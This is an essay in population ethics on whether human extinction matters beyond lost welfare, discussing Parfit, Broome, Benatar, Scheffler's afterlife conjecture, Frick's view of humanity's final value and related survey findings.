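# Does humanity's survival matter beyond welfare? Scheffler, Frick and Finneron-Burns on human extinction

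## The welfare-based case against extinction and its critics

Humanity could go extinct through war, disease, a technology that escapes control, or a general decision to stop having children. Philosophers who think extinction would be bad usually point to the people it would kill and, above all, to the people who would never live because of it. This second concern rests on welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The future could hold an enormous number of happy lives, and extinction would prevent all of them.

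Three contemporary philosophers explain the reasons against extinction without relying on that loss. Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already value, and he thinks much of it depends on there being later generations. Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks what others owe to the people who are alive when extinction comes. She denies that the loss of humanity or its civilisation makes extinction wrong. The welfare-based argument is older than these accounts, and much of their appeal comes from its weaknesses.

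### Three questions and three cases

Whether extinction would be bad, whether causing it would be wrong, and whether people now alive have reason to care about it are separate questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others. An asteroid that killed everyone would be bad even though nobody had done wrong. Someone can care whether her language survives and still doubt that the world would be worse without it. The philosopher Émile Torres, inviting colleagues to take a survey in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, asked separately whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral and whether causing or allowing it would be wrong. Torres also asked what changes if extinction is entirely voluntary, or if a new species replaces us.

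Those variations matter enough to fix three test cases:

- **Case A.** Something kills everyone.
- **Case B.** Everyone freely chooses to have no children. Nobody suffers, and the last people live out good lives.
- **Case C.** Humans die out, and flourishing AI successors remain: artificial minds that carry on after humans, or in their place.

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so that adding a happy life improves it. A totalist who expects a long and happy future must think case B nearly as bad as case A, because the people who would have lived later vastly outnumber the people now alive. The totalist's view of case C depends on whether the successors have welfare, and how much. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds,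 each with a psychology much like ours, and remarks that many of us would find it very different in value from extinction as people normally picture it. He also notes that the ease of copying digital minds might allow them to make the future extremely good or extremely bad.

### From Sidgwick to Parfit

Case B predates the nuclear age. Henry Sidgwick (1907) wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", at least if human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He saw that this seems to make every celibate person a criminal, and answered that one person may stay childless because nobody fears that too many others will do the same. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, thinks the tradition went wrong with Sidgwick's book, first published in 1874, and blames him for including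 merely possible people in the utilitarian sum.

The case came back in the 1970s. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but happy enough not to mind, and judged that it would be wrong for a whole generation to take it. Gregory Kavka supposed that everyone agrees to sterilisation in order to consume and pollute without worrying about descendants. In the University of Notre Dame's excerpts from his 1978 essay “The Futurity Problem”, he concedes that nobody could call this unfair to future generations, since there would be none. But he argues that whatever makes present lives valuable (pleasure, love, accomplishment) would almost certainly be present in future lives too, and that this seems a reason to create them. Survival would also continue humanity's artistic, intellectual and scientific work. Kavka adds that we respect a person who chooses a long life of growing achievement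 over a short and lavish one, so we should prefer the same for the species. This analogy is weaker than his other arguments, because a person who chooses the long life is there to enjoy it, whereas the extra years of a species go to other people.

The version now usually cited is Derek Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. They are right if only deaths count, since with eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion and killing the rest adds only 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.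 If its whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could still have the rest of that history.

Parfit named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness. Others think mere sums of happiness have little value, and they would mourn the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements lie in the future. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself support totalism, because one can accept Parfit's ranking without caring about the number of happy lives. Parfit also cites Sidgwick for the view that the *destruction* of mankind would be the greatest crime, but Sidgwick's example was a refusal to have children, which destroys nobody. A totalist can treat the two as nearly equivalent, and many critics think this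 is the problem with totalism.

### How ordinary people judge the comparison

Parfit guessed well about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his three outcomes to members of the British and American public and to Oxford students. They replaced 99% with 80%, to make recovery seem more plausible, and "nuclear war" with an unspecified catastrophe. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and total extinction as worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

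Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras; in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future that was better than today in every way. The researchers also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential) as their most important cause.

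| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Britain (1,251 people) | US (855) | Oxford students (196) | Risk-reduction group (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The reminder's effect fits this conclusion, but the sterilisation result is weaker evidence for it because, among Americans, the difference from the basic version fell just short of statistical significance. Sterilisation by catastrophe also differs from case B, where people choose.

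The jump in the last row is the largest. The text for that condition described a happy future, but it also told participants that with extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Either of Parfit's two groups could have given the same answer, so the jump doesn't establish that the public turns totalist when told about the happy future.

Later evidence suggests that people give the non-welfare reasons considerable weight. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two American surveys and one Chinese survey in which 66% to 70% of participants said that human extinction within about a century would be bad. Another 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten called it good. The reasons that American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human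 progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. These findings do not settle who is right, but they give little support to the claim that common sense already counts unlived happy lives as the main loss.

### The Argument from Additional Lives

Frick calls the welfare-based case the Argument from Additional Lives. In five premises it runs roughly as follows:

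1. Other things equal, adding a person with a life worth living makes the world better.
2. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will live in the future.
3. Their lives will, on the whole, be worth living.
4. The good of these lives is not outweighed by bad effects of human survival on anyone else.
5. We have moral reason to make the world better, and stronger reason the greater the improvement.

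It follows that we have very strong reason to ensure that humanity survives.

The numbers behind the second premise give the argument its force. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he offers as conservative, of at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives of normal length. Nick Beckstead, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued from the same kind of scale. Suppose some policy lowers the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001%, or one in ten million. Multiply the lives by the change in probability:

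10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−7</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup>

The policy's expected value is a billion lives, equal to more than a tenth of the people now alive. If that is right, almost nothing else a government does is worth as much as a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

People don't reason this way, even after training. Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some American participants to multiply probabilities by stakes, and most of them solved the practice problems. The researchers asked both trained and untrained participants how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20% in the trained group and 22% in the untrained group. The training didn't change participants' priorities either. Perhaps they didn't apply the lesson to extinction, or perhaps they accepted the multiplication but rejected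 the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> because they don't count people who might never exist. The study did not measure whether participants count such people.

Premises 3 and 4 are partly predictions about how the future will go. Mogensen notes that Parfit, in his last discussion of the subject, said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. Todd May, whom Mogensen also cites, thinks humans inflict so much torment on animals that we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable. A totalist can't dismiss this as misanthropy, because totalism implies that extinction would be good if future suffering outweighed future happiness. The enormous numbers used to argue that extinction would be a catastrophe would then strengthen the case for it.

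Premise 1 faces its own objection. If each extra life worth living adds value, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of people with superb lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and held that classical utilitarianism implies it. He looked for a theory that avoids it and several other problems, but admitted that he had not found one.

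### Neutral about making happy people

Many people doubt premise 1 for the simpler reason that they don't think adding happy people improves the world. Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality: adding a person with a life worth living makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. It fits naturally with a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters morally is how acts affect people who do or will exist, not how much good the world contains. The public seems torn. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4.

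If the intuition is right, the Argument from Additional Lives fails at its first step, and the 10<sup>16</sup> lives drop out. So it matters whether the intuition is even coherent. Write each outcome as a list of welfare levels, one for each person, with a dash for someone who never exists:

- R = (5, 3, 5, –)
- S = (5, 3, 5, 3)
- T = (5, 3, 5, 5)

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, S and T would each be as good as R, since each only adds a fourth person to R, and so S and T would be equally good. But T is plainly better than S, because the same four people exist in both, the fourth is better off in T, and nobody is worse off.

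A defender can say instead that R and S are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Two careers can be incommensurate in this way, so that a small pay rise in one doesn't make it better than the other. R can then be incommensurate with both S and T even though T is better than S.

Broome objects that neutrality of this sort is "greedy". Four more outcomes show what he means:

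- U = (3, 2, 5, –)
- V = (3, 2, 5, 2)
- W = (3, 2, 4, 4)
- X = (3, 4, 4, 2)

Going from U to W, the third person loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and a fourth person comes into existence, which is supposed to be neutral. W should therefore be worse than U, but the defender can't say so. V merely adds someone to U, so by neutrality it isn't worse than U. W is better than V, since it has more total welfare, spread more evenly. If W were worse than U, V would be too. The supposedly neutral addition has swallowed up a real harm. According to *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, Harvard University's summary of a talk he gave, Broome fears that this could swallow all our assessments of environmental and social policies, because nearly all of them change who will exist. He thought this was probably a reason to give up the intuition, but granted that doing without it is even harder, because we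 would then have to put a value on every change in future population.

Frick uses X to defend neutrality against the charge of greediness. Like W, X takes one unit from the third person and adds a fourth. But it also gives two units to the second person, so the original three are better off overall than in U. It would be odd to insist that X is worse than U. X and W contain the same welfare levels, distributed among different people, so anyone who ranks outcomes impartially must rank them equally. W therefore isn't worse than U either. If this is right, greediness comes from combining neutrality with impartiality rather than from neutrality alone. W looks worse because the third person loses while nobody who would have existed anyway gains. That may well make it wrong to choose W over U, but it needn't make W a worse outcome.

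This seems a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but it creates a problem in case A. Preventing case A saves eight billion people and leads to a vast later population. If the later lives fall within the range of welfare that counts as neutral, they can cancel out the benefit to the eight billion, and the defender may be unable to say that preventing the catastrophe makes the world better. The objection to killing everyone would then have to rest on what killing does to its victims, or on some value other than welfare.

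### Benatar's welcome for a humane extinction

On the intuition of neutrality, case B involves no loss of welfare that anyone need regret. David Benatar goes further. In a 2006 passage that Mogensen quotes, he says it would be better "if there were no more people". Benatar's antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, rests on an asymmetry. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy the absence, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it. A person who never exists therefore avoids every pain and misses nothing, so coming into existence is always a harm, however good the life. Benatar would welcome a gradual and humane version of case B, but he doesn't endorse case A, because killing harms people who already exist.

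The argument condemns even a blissful life that contains one pinprick, and most philosophers take that as a sign that the argument is flawed. The main reply is that the joys a child would have may give nobody a reason to create that child, but can still compensate for the pains of the same life when we ask whether starting it was a harm. Mogensen argues broadly along these lines that one can accept a reason against creating miserable people, and no reason to create happy ones, without becoming an antinatalist. Defenders of neutrality need some such reply, because any long future will contain some miserable lives, and if happy lives counted for nothing against them, extinction would always be better. Greediness was a problem in Broome's cases of harm, but it helps here. If adding happy people can prevent a harm to existing people from making an outcome worse, it can do the same for the badness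 of some miserable lives, so a future that contains both happy and miserable lives need not be worse than no future.

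## Scheffler's argument that our values depend on future people

While the welfare-based argument is about people who would never live, Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from people who are alive now and asks how much of what they care about would still matter to them if they learned that nobody would come after them. He gave this work as two Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, which became the core of a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that also includes replies by the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, among others. Scheffler uses "the collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people on earth after one's own death, which most of us take for granted. He does not believe in a life after death for the person who dies. When he writes about what "we" value, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is.

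### The doomsday scenario

Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they won't be there to see it. If he is right, we care about more than our own experiences. Our distress at the thought of the collision is itself an experience, but we wouldn't feel it if the collision didn't already matter to us.

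Few people would start adding up the consequences, either. The collision would end all love and creativity, but also all torture and oppression, and it isn't immediately obvious which total is larger. Scheffler takes our lack of interest in the sum as a sign that we want something other than the best total outcome. This is weak evidence. As Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, people may skip the sum because they already assume that the good outweighs the bad. Scheffler mentions a similar reply and says only that he doesn't find it very plausible.

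Scheffler thinks we would feel profound dismay, partly because we want the things we value to last. He calls this the conservative side of valuing. On his account, valuing something involves believing it is valuable, being emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. If a woman said she valued her choir but didn't care whether it folded next week, we would wonder what she meant.

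The dismay would also affect which activities people thought worth doing. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its benefit would go to patients over many years, so the asteroid would remove most of the reason to look for one. The same applies to much political reform and to building anything meant to last. Fewer people would want children. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship, and he expects the pursuit of comfort and pleasure to be affected least.

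An obvious objection is that the example tells us nothing new, because nobody pursues a goal she knows she can't reach. Scheffler agrees that nobody does this, but his point is that researchers cheerfully work towards cures they don't expect to live to see. The deaths of everyone else would make the work seem pointless to them, even though their own deaths don't.

### Infertility and the afterlife conjecture

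The asteroid kills everyone you love who is still alive thirty days after your death, and horror at that could explain most of the reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humanity has become infertile and no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, so there are no particular victims to grieve for. Any remaining horror must concern the end of humanity as such, or its effect on people already alive. The scenario resembles case B, except that no one chooses the outcome.

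In James's novel, apathy spreads even to pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. The British government opens national porn shops because people are losing interest in sex. Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on every detail of the novel. He asks his audience to grant only what he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He allows that people would still want relief from severe pain and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

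Frankfurt doubts that the damage would go so far. In a passage that Altshuler quotes in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Frankfurt says that painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet may be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even if the audience has only thirty days left. Altshuler answers that believing in the value of philosophy doesn't guarantee the will to produce more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, before anyone can find it, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time there writing replies to Scheffler. This is a fair point about hard work, but the island also cuts Frankfurt off from his contemporaries. Altshuler concedes that the example doesn't yet establish a need for *future* readers.

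The novel is also weaker evidence than Scheffler suggests. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, notes that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods, knowing that nobody will look after them in old age. In the 2006 film, factions keep fighting after a child is born. Scheffler anticipates the worry about old age by supposing that robots could care for the last generation. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. He may be right, but his conjecture is still a guess about a situation that nobody has been in.

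### Would losing heart be a mistake?

Even if the guess is correct, Wolf thinks the people in the infertile world would be wrong to despair. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Death and the Afterlife*, she expects the news to be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another.

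Scheffler prepares for this objection in his second lecture by separating three claims:

- **Attitudinal:** things matter to us only while we are confident that there will be a collective afterlife.
- **Evaluative:** things really are valuable only if there will be one.
- **Justificatory:** we are justified in caring about things only if there will be one.

Scheffler intends each claim to cover many of the things we care about, with exceptions such as pain relief. The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To connect it to the others, he imagines a powerful being who offers the infertile world either a real future or a drug that makes people falsely believe in one. We would not think the two offers equally good, because people who took the drug would be mistaken to care as they did. So we seem to accept the evaluative and justificatory claims, though Scheffler grants that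 they may still be false. He thinks they are hard to deny for cancer research but is unsure about intellectual work. If a historian facing human extinction lost interest in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making an error, or he might have discovered that the research's value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

Timmerman's case of an ice sculptor makes the historian's reaction look more like an error. Alice is carving a sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, there will be no photographs, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While carving, she learns that humanity is infertile. The same people will still enjoy the sculpture as much as she expected, so it is hard to see what value her work has lost. The example doesn't show that the cancer researcher, whose future patients will never exist, is making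 an error, but it suggests that many activities aimed at the present would keep their value.

Timmerman also argues that even the cancer researcher could do well. If she takes up other work that brings the total value of her life up to at least what she had expected, the loss of a future has not made her life worse than she expected. His main suggestion is fighting extreme poverty, which would still save people alive now. He restricts the claim to a world where society holds together and people have many years left. He also thinks sadness would still be appropriate, both because the world contains less good than people had reason to expect and because some would lose goods central to who they are, such as the children they had planned for.

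However, people can already relieve poverty today, and they can also pursue cancer research and other projects that need a future. Infertility would free people to use up resources they now save for later, but otherwise it would mostly remove options. Timmerman therefore gives good reasons to think that the last people could live as well as they had expected to, but weaker reasons to think that they would lose nothing.

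### From catastrophe to "matters more"

Scheffler draws his most striking conclusion by comparing infertility with a fact we already live with:

1. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long. World leaders hold no crisis meetings about this, and it doesn't lead most people to think their activities worthless.
2. In the infertile world, everyone now alive will also die at the normal time, yet people would regard their situation as a catastrophe and lose confidence in much of what they do.
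3. For people now living, the only difference is that nobody new will be born.
4. So, in some respects, the coming into existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

Surprise might explain the contrast, since we grow up knowing that we will die, whereas James's characters grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler agrees that such a shock would have a large effect, but he thinks people raised as the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Altshuler raises another version of the worry, that we choose our projects as mortals and fit them to a mortal life, often by contributing to something that others will finish. A proper comparison would need immortals who suddenly learn that they will die, and their projects might collapse too.

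Hiller objects to the inference itself. Suppose you are crossing a desert with no water and a basket of apples and oranges. The full basket is worth 110 to you, the oranges alone are worth 100, and an empty basket is worth 0. If you lose the apples and then the oranges, the first loss is 10 and the second is 100. It doesn't follow that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because the apples alone might also have been worth 100, and then whichever fruit you lost last would look more valuable.

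In the same way, we have already "lost" the indefinite survival of present people, and infertility takes away future people as well. To find out which matters more, we would have to consider a world where present people live on indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller suspects that many would choose that world over one where, as now, people die and new generations replace them. He admits that this is an armchair guess too, and wants philosophers to work with social scientists on it.

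Scheffler does offer a more direct comparison between dying sooner with humanity surviving you and living longer as the only human on earth. He would choose to die sooner, but concedes that this is largely because life without other people would seem worthless to him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant in which you live to old age among other people and humanity perishes when you do. That removes the loneliness, but your contemporaries still die with you, so choosing an earlier death might express concern for them rather than for the unborn.

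Hiller's objection succeeds against the general claim that strangers matter more to us than we ourselves do, but a narrower claim survives. In the world as it is, people can know that they will die and still find their activities worthwhile, but if the conjecture is true, many could not do so without successors. Scheffler himself says that his argument is more about our dependence on people who don't yet exist than about hidden altruism. Wolf and Frankfurt go further, saying it reveals a self-regarding reason to hope that humanity continues, because each of us would suffer from the loss of heart.

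Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, warns against ranking a necessary condition above the things it makes possible. The Big Bang was necessary for everything we care about, but nobody concludes that it matters more to us than our children. Scheffler had considered a similar example, a mineral whose absence from our diet would make us lose interest in life. He replies that humanity's future also matters to us in its own right, and that its loss would strike us as a *reason* to care less about other things. This reply distinguishes humanity's future from the mineral, but doesn't establish how much that future matters compared with the people we love.

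### Alvy Singer's homework

Humanity will end some day in any case. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own natural death. Scheffler isn't sure we have a reason for being untroubled by the distant end. He guesses that we can't fit billions of years into the framework we use to judge what matters, and that we only need humanity to last a healthy and indefinitely long time after us. Wolf instead takes the joke to suggest that if Alvy should do his homework despite the eventual end, people facing a nearer end should carry on as well.

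Johnston thinks Scheffler's view threatens to turn human life into a Ponzi scheme. Suppose a life can be full of value only if later lives are too. The last generation has no successors, so its lives can't be full of value. Then neither can the lives of the generation before it, and so on back through history. Scheffler claims only that we need humanity to have a future. Johnston doubts that Scheffler can limit his claim in this way, because a future of gangs fighting across the galaxy would be as demoralising as no future. Johnston argues instead that much of what makes life good, such as music, conversation and play, needs no validation from later generations.

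Scheffler can avoid the regress if our values depend only partly on future people. If the last people's lives are poorer without successors but still contain a good deal of value, the generation before them has successors whose lives are valuable, and the argument goes no further back. His exceptions for friendship and relief from pain suggest that the dependence is partial. But he would then have to give up his boldest statements, including the suggestion that without a future the idea of things mattering would be insecure.

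The argument is also limited in time, and this limit is harder to remove. Frick objects that this kind of concern fades with distance. Johnston similarly argues that a self-regarding reason to avoid demoralisation might be satisfied if humanity lasted a few generations after one's death. Most of the loss in Parfit's comparison would come much later.

### Four reasons to worry about future generations

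Scheffler's second book on the subject, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), sets out reasons that go beyond our need for successors. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, describe four kinds:

- **Interest.** Many of our activities get their value from being part of something that continues, so we are worse off if it stops.
- **Love.** Many people love humanity, and would grieve at its end even if their own projects were unaffected.
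- **Valuation.** Songs, friendships and traditions would disappear along with the people who value them, and valuing these things includes wanting them to last.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on us for their existence and living conditions, while we depend on them for the value of our activities and for our peace of mind.

Scheffler presents these mainly as non-moral reasons that arise from existing attachments. He does not think that a thing's value alone gives us much reason to create more of it. This separates his view from totalism and lets him explain why extinction matters to us without first solving the population puzzles that occupied Parfit and Broome.

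Hilary Greaves doubts that the four reasons amount to a separate account. If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it somewhat grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of an enormous number of people is at stake. If reasons of love and valuation show only that we care, they leave open whether we should. And if we care because future people really matter, she thinks the explanation is broadly utilitarian after all.

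Scheffler denies that his reasons are merely self-interested. He says we have such a strong interest in humanity's survival because it already matters to us. Meijers and Wolters infer that love is probably the basic reason and that interest and reciprocity grow out of it. This answers the charge of selfishness, but it makes Greaves's question about justification more pressing, because Scheffler's reasons then depend on whether humanity deserves that love. Greaves's final step is less convincing, since someone can think that humanity, or its music, is worth preserving without thinking that each additional happy life makes the world better. The missing justification might therefore come from a value other than welfare, and Frick tries to supply one.

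Meijers and Wolters also wonder how strong these reasons are. They point out that people in rich countries may have non-moral reasons to fight poverty, but that these seem trivial compared with how bad poverty is. They suggest that Scheffler's reasons could have moral force, however. If justice requires us to protect one another's ability to lead a good life, and that ability depends on humanity having a future, then we may owe it to our *contemporaries* to secure one. Finneron-Burns likewise allows that losing heart would harm the last people.

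### What the conjecture implies for the three cases

If the afterlife conjecture is true, people who see extinction coming lose something important even if nobody dies early. People now alive therefore have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on counting the lives that would never be lived. But the conjecture doesn't establish that a world without people is worse, or that those who cause extinction wrong anyone who would have been born. It also gives no reason to prefer a large future population to a small one that flourishes.

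In case A, the attitudinal claim applies only if people have warning, because an asteroid that struck without notice would leave nobody time to despair. Scheffler could still say that the victims' unfinished work had been worth less than they thought, but he would need the more doubtful evaluative claim to support this.

Case B supposes that the last people live out good lives. Scheffler would probably doubt that they could, at least without losing much of what makes our lives good. If they nevertheless remained content, his reasons of love and valuation would still apply to anyone who cared about humanity or its traditions, but would have little force for a generation that had stopped caring.

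Scheffler discusses case C only in a footnote, where he considers a new species of nonhuman persons appearing as humans die out. He thinks such successors might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that we would find them as good as human survivors, even though we know that future humans will change in ways we wouldn't welcome. He explains this partly by saying that we imagine ourselves having a place in the social world that continues after our deaths, and he doubts that a world of nonhuman persons would give us one. This is a prediction about our attachments, and people who felt at home with artificial minds might react differently.

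## The final value of humanity and replacement by AI

Scheffler's reasons of love leave open whether humanity deserves that love, but Frick assumes that it does. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as he thinks cultures, great works of art and natural wonders are. He thinks humanity is special because of what its members can do, such as reason, respond to moral considerations, make music and understand their own history. Because his reason against extinction rests on humanity's own value, it is impersonal and would hold even if extinction harmed or wronged nobody.

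### From value to preservation

The Argument from the Final Value of Humanity runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Valuing a lasting thing for its own sake includes seeing reason to preserve it.
3. Humanity lasts only if each generation produces another.
4. So each generation has a pro tanto reason, one that counts for something but can be outweighed, to keep humanity going.

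Frick asks readers to grant the first step and doesn't try to prove it. Anyone who thinks that only welfare is valuable for its own sake will reject the argument at that step.

For the second step he can draw on the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a kind of conservatism, which he cites. Cohen argued that people who value an existing thing have reason to keep it, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. On this view, a college that replaced its library whenever it was offered a slightly better one would be treating buildings as mere containers for value. Cohen regarded this preference for existing things as a bias that a large enough gain could override. Mogensen groups the two philosophers as conservatives about humanity.

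Unlike Scheffler's argument, this one is not limited in time, because people in the year 3000 will have the same reason to continue humanity as people have now.

Cherishing humanity also gives no reason to make each generation larger. If lives go equally well, a totalist is indifferent between a hundred billion people living all at once and a billion people living in each of a hundred generations. Someone who cherishes humanity will prefer the second, much as someone who loves Welsh wants people to speak it next century but need not want twice as many speakers today.

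In *'Humanity'*, a later paper on what the word means, Finneron-Burns doubts that this works. We can want the Great Sphinx to last without wanting more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity can't last unless new people are created. If we value humans collectively, and respecting their value doesn't commit us to creating more of them, then respecting it is compatible with extinction. If we value humanity as something over and above its members, she asks how we could prolong it without creating more of them. Her comparison with a forest suggests an answer. People who value a forest must replace the trees that die, but they needn't enlarge it. Similarly, the value of humanity as a whole gives us a reason to create new people, but only as many as it takes to sustain humanity. As Finneron-Burns says, nobody can state exactly how many that is, but the number of trees needed to sustain a forest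 is just as vague, and it still makes sense to conserve forests.

### Rhinos and jazz

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) had already questioned whether valuing something means wanting it to last longer. If more generations of white rhinos are better than fewer, he asks, why isn't it also better to have more white rhinos now? He adds that although jazz is valuable, we don't regret that the sixteenth century had none. More broadly, he argues that humanity will end at some point whatever we do, and that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when.

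Frick replies that we can respond to a thing's value by cherishing, respecting or protecting it, not only by creating more instances of it. A conservationist who wants rhinos to survive as a species can therefore value a larger herd only as insurance. The reply also applies to jazz, because there was no jazz to protect in 1550, whereas someone who learned today that nobody would ever play it again would have something to regret.

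The reply is less effective against the doubt about timing. It explains why people who already have humanity in their care should keep it going, but it doesn't establish that a universe in which humanity lasts a million years is better than one in which it lasts half as long. Frick may not need that claim, since his conclusion concerns what we have reason to do. But some good things, such as a party, don't call for prolonging at all, so Frick has to show that humanity is worth prolonging in the way a language is. This is plausible for now because science and justice are unfinished, as Parfit's second group would stress, though it might not be for a species that had completed everything it set out to do.

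In case B, where everyone freely chooses to have no children, Frick's reason applies even if the last people are content. But it applies to the generation as a whole, and one childless couple doesn't threaten humanity. Frick leaves open how strong the reason is, and therefore whether it could outweigh everyone's freedom to decide about children.

### How much is humanity worth?

Frick thinks humanity's value gives us reason to want it to flourish, not to see that it "grimly soldiers on". If our descendants' lives were not worth living, he thinks the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". If it were outweighed, humanity would keep its value but the suffering would count for more, whereas if it were cancelled, humanity would no longer have the value that called for preserving it.

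Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses bad futures to test what he calls additional value views, which add some further value, such as humanity's final value, to the welfare of future people. In his example, people will be born into the indefinite future, and all their lives will be barely worth living. Nearly everyone would prefer this to extinction. He then changes the lives, one at a time, into lives that are barely *not* worth living. At some point, survival stops being better than extinction. On a view that counts only welfare, this happens when the good and bad lives exactly balance. If humanity has additional value, it should happen later, and Fanciullo asks how much later.

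A small example makes the problem clearer. Suppose there will be a million future people, each with a life worth either +1 or −1, and let *V* be humanity's final value on the same scale. If *k* of the lives are bad, survival is better than extinction when

*V* + 1,000,000 − 2*k* > 0

With *V* = 0, the tipping point is 500,000 bad lives, and with *V* = 1,000 it is 500,500. If 500,001 bad lives are enough to make survival no better than extinction, *V* can be at most 2, so humanity's supposedly great value is no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If *V* is larger, Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose a figure.

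Fanciullo considers whether survival and extinction could be incommensurate in the middle of the range, with neither better and the two not exactly equal. But he thinks survival must become definitely worse than extinction at some point before every life is bad, and that point is just as hard to justify.

He admits that none of this shows additional value views to be false, since humanity's value might have a definite weight that we don't know. Other values raise the same difficulty. Nobody can say how many people's convenience would justify demolishing a cathedral, but few conclude that cathedrals have no value beyond the pleasure they give. So the argument shows that Frick's account is incomplete, which Frick could accept.

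The limit of 2 also depends on *V* staying the same however badly people's lives go. If misery cancels humanity's value, *V* could be enormous in a good future and zero in a bad one. Fanciullo discusses such views in a follow-up, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), which distinguishes outright from conditional value views and argues that many conditional views avoid the recent attacks entirely but face a further challenge. The simplest version is awkward because a great value could vanish when a single life became slightly worse. Letting the value fade gradually would avoid the sudden drop, but would require specifying how quickly it fades.

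In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton examines a related proposal from some critics of utilitarianism, that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. They suggest this because losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one doesn't, even though the dystopia may contain more net happiness. Clifton argues that the proposal faces similar but more robust objections. People in a dystopia can reason too, and a populous dystopia might contain more reasoning than a small utopia. Narveson's slogan also has a counterpart, that we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people.

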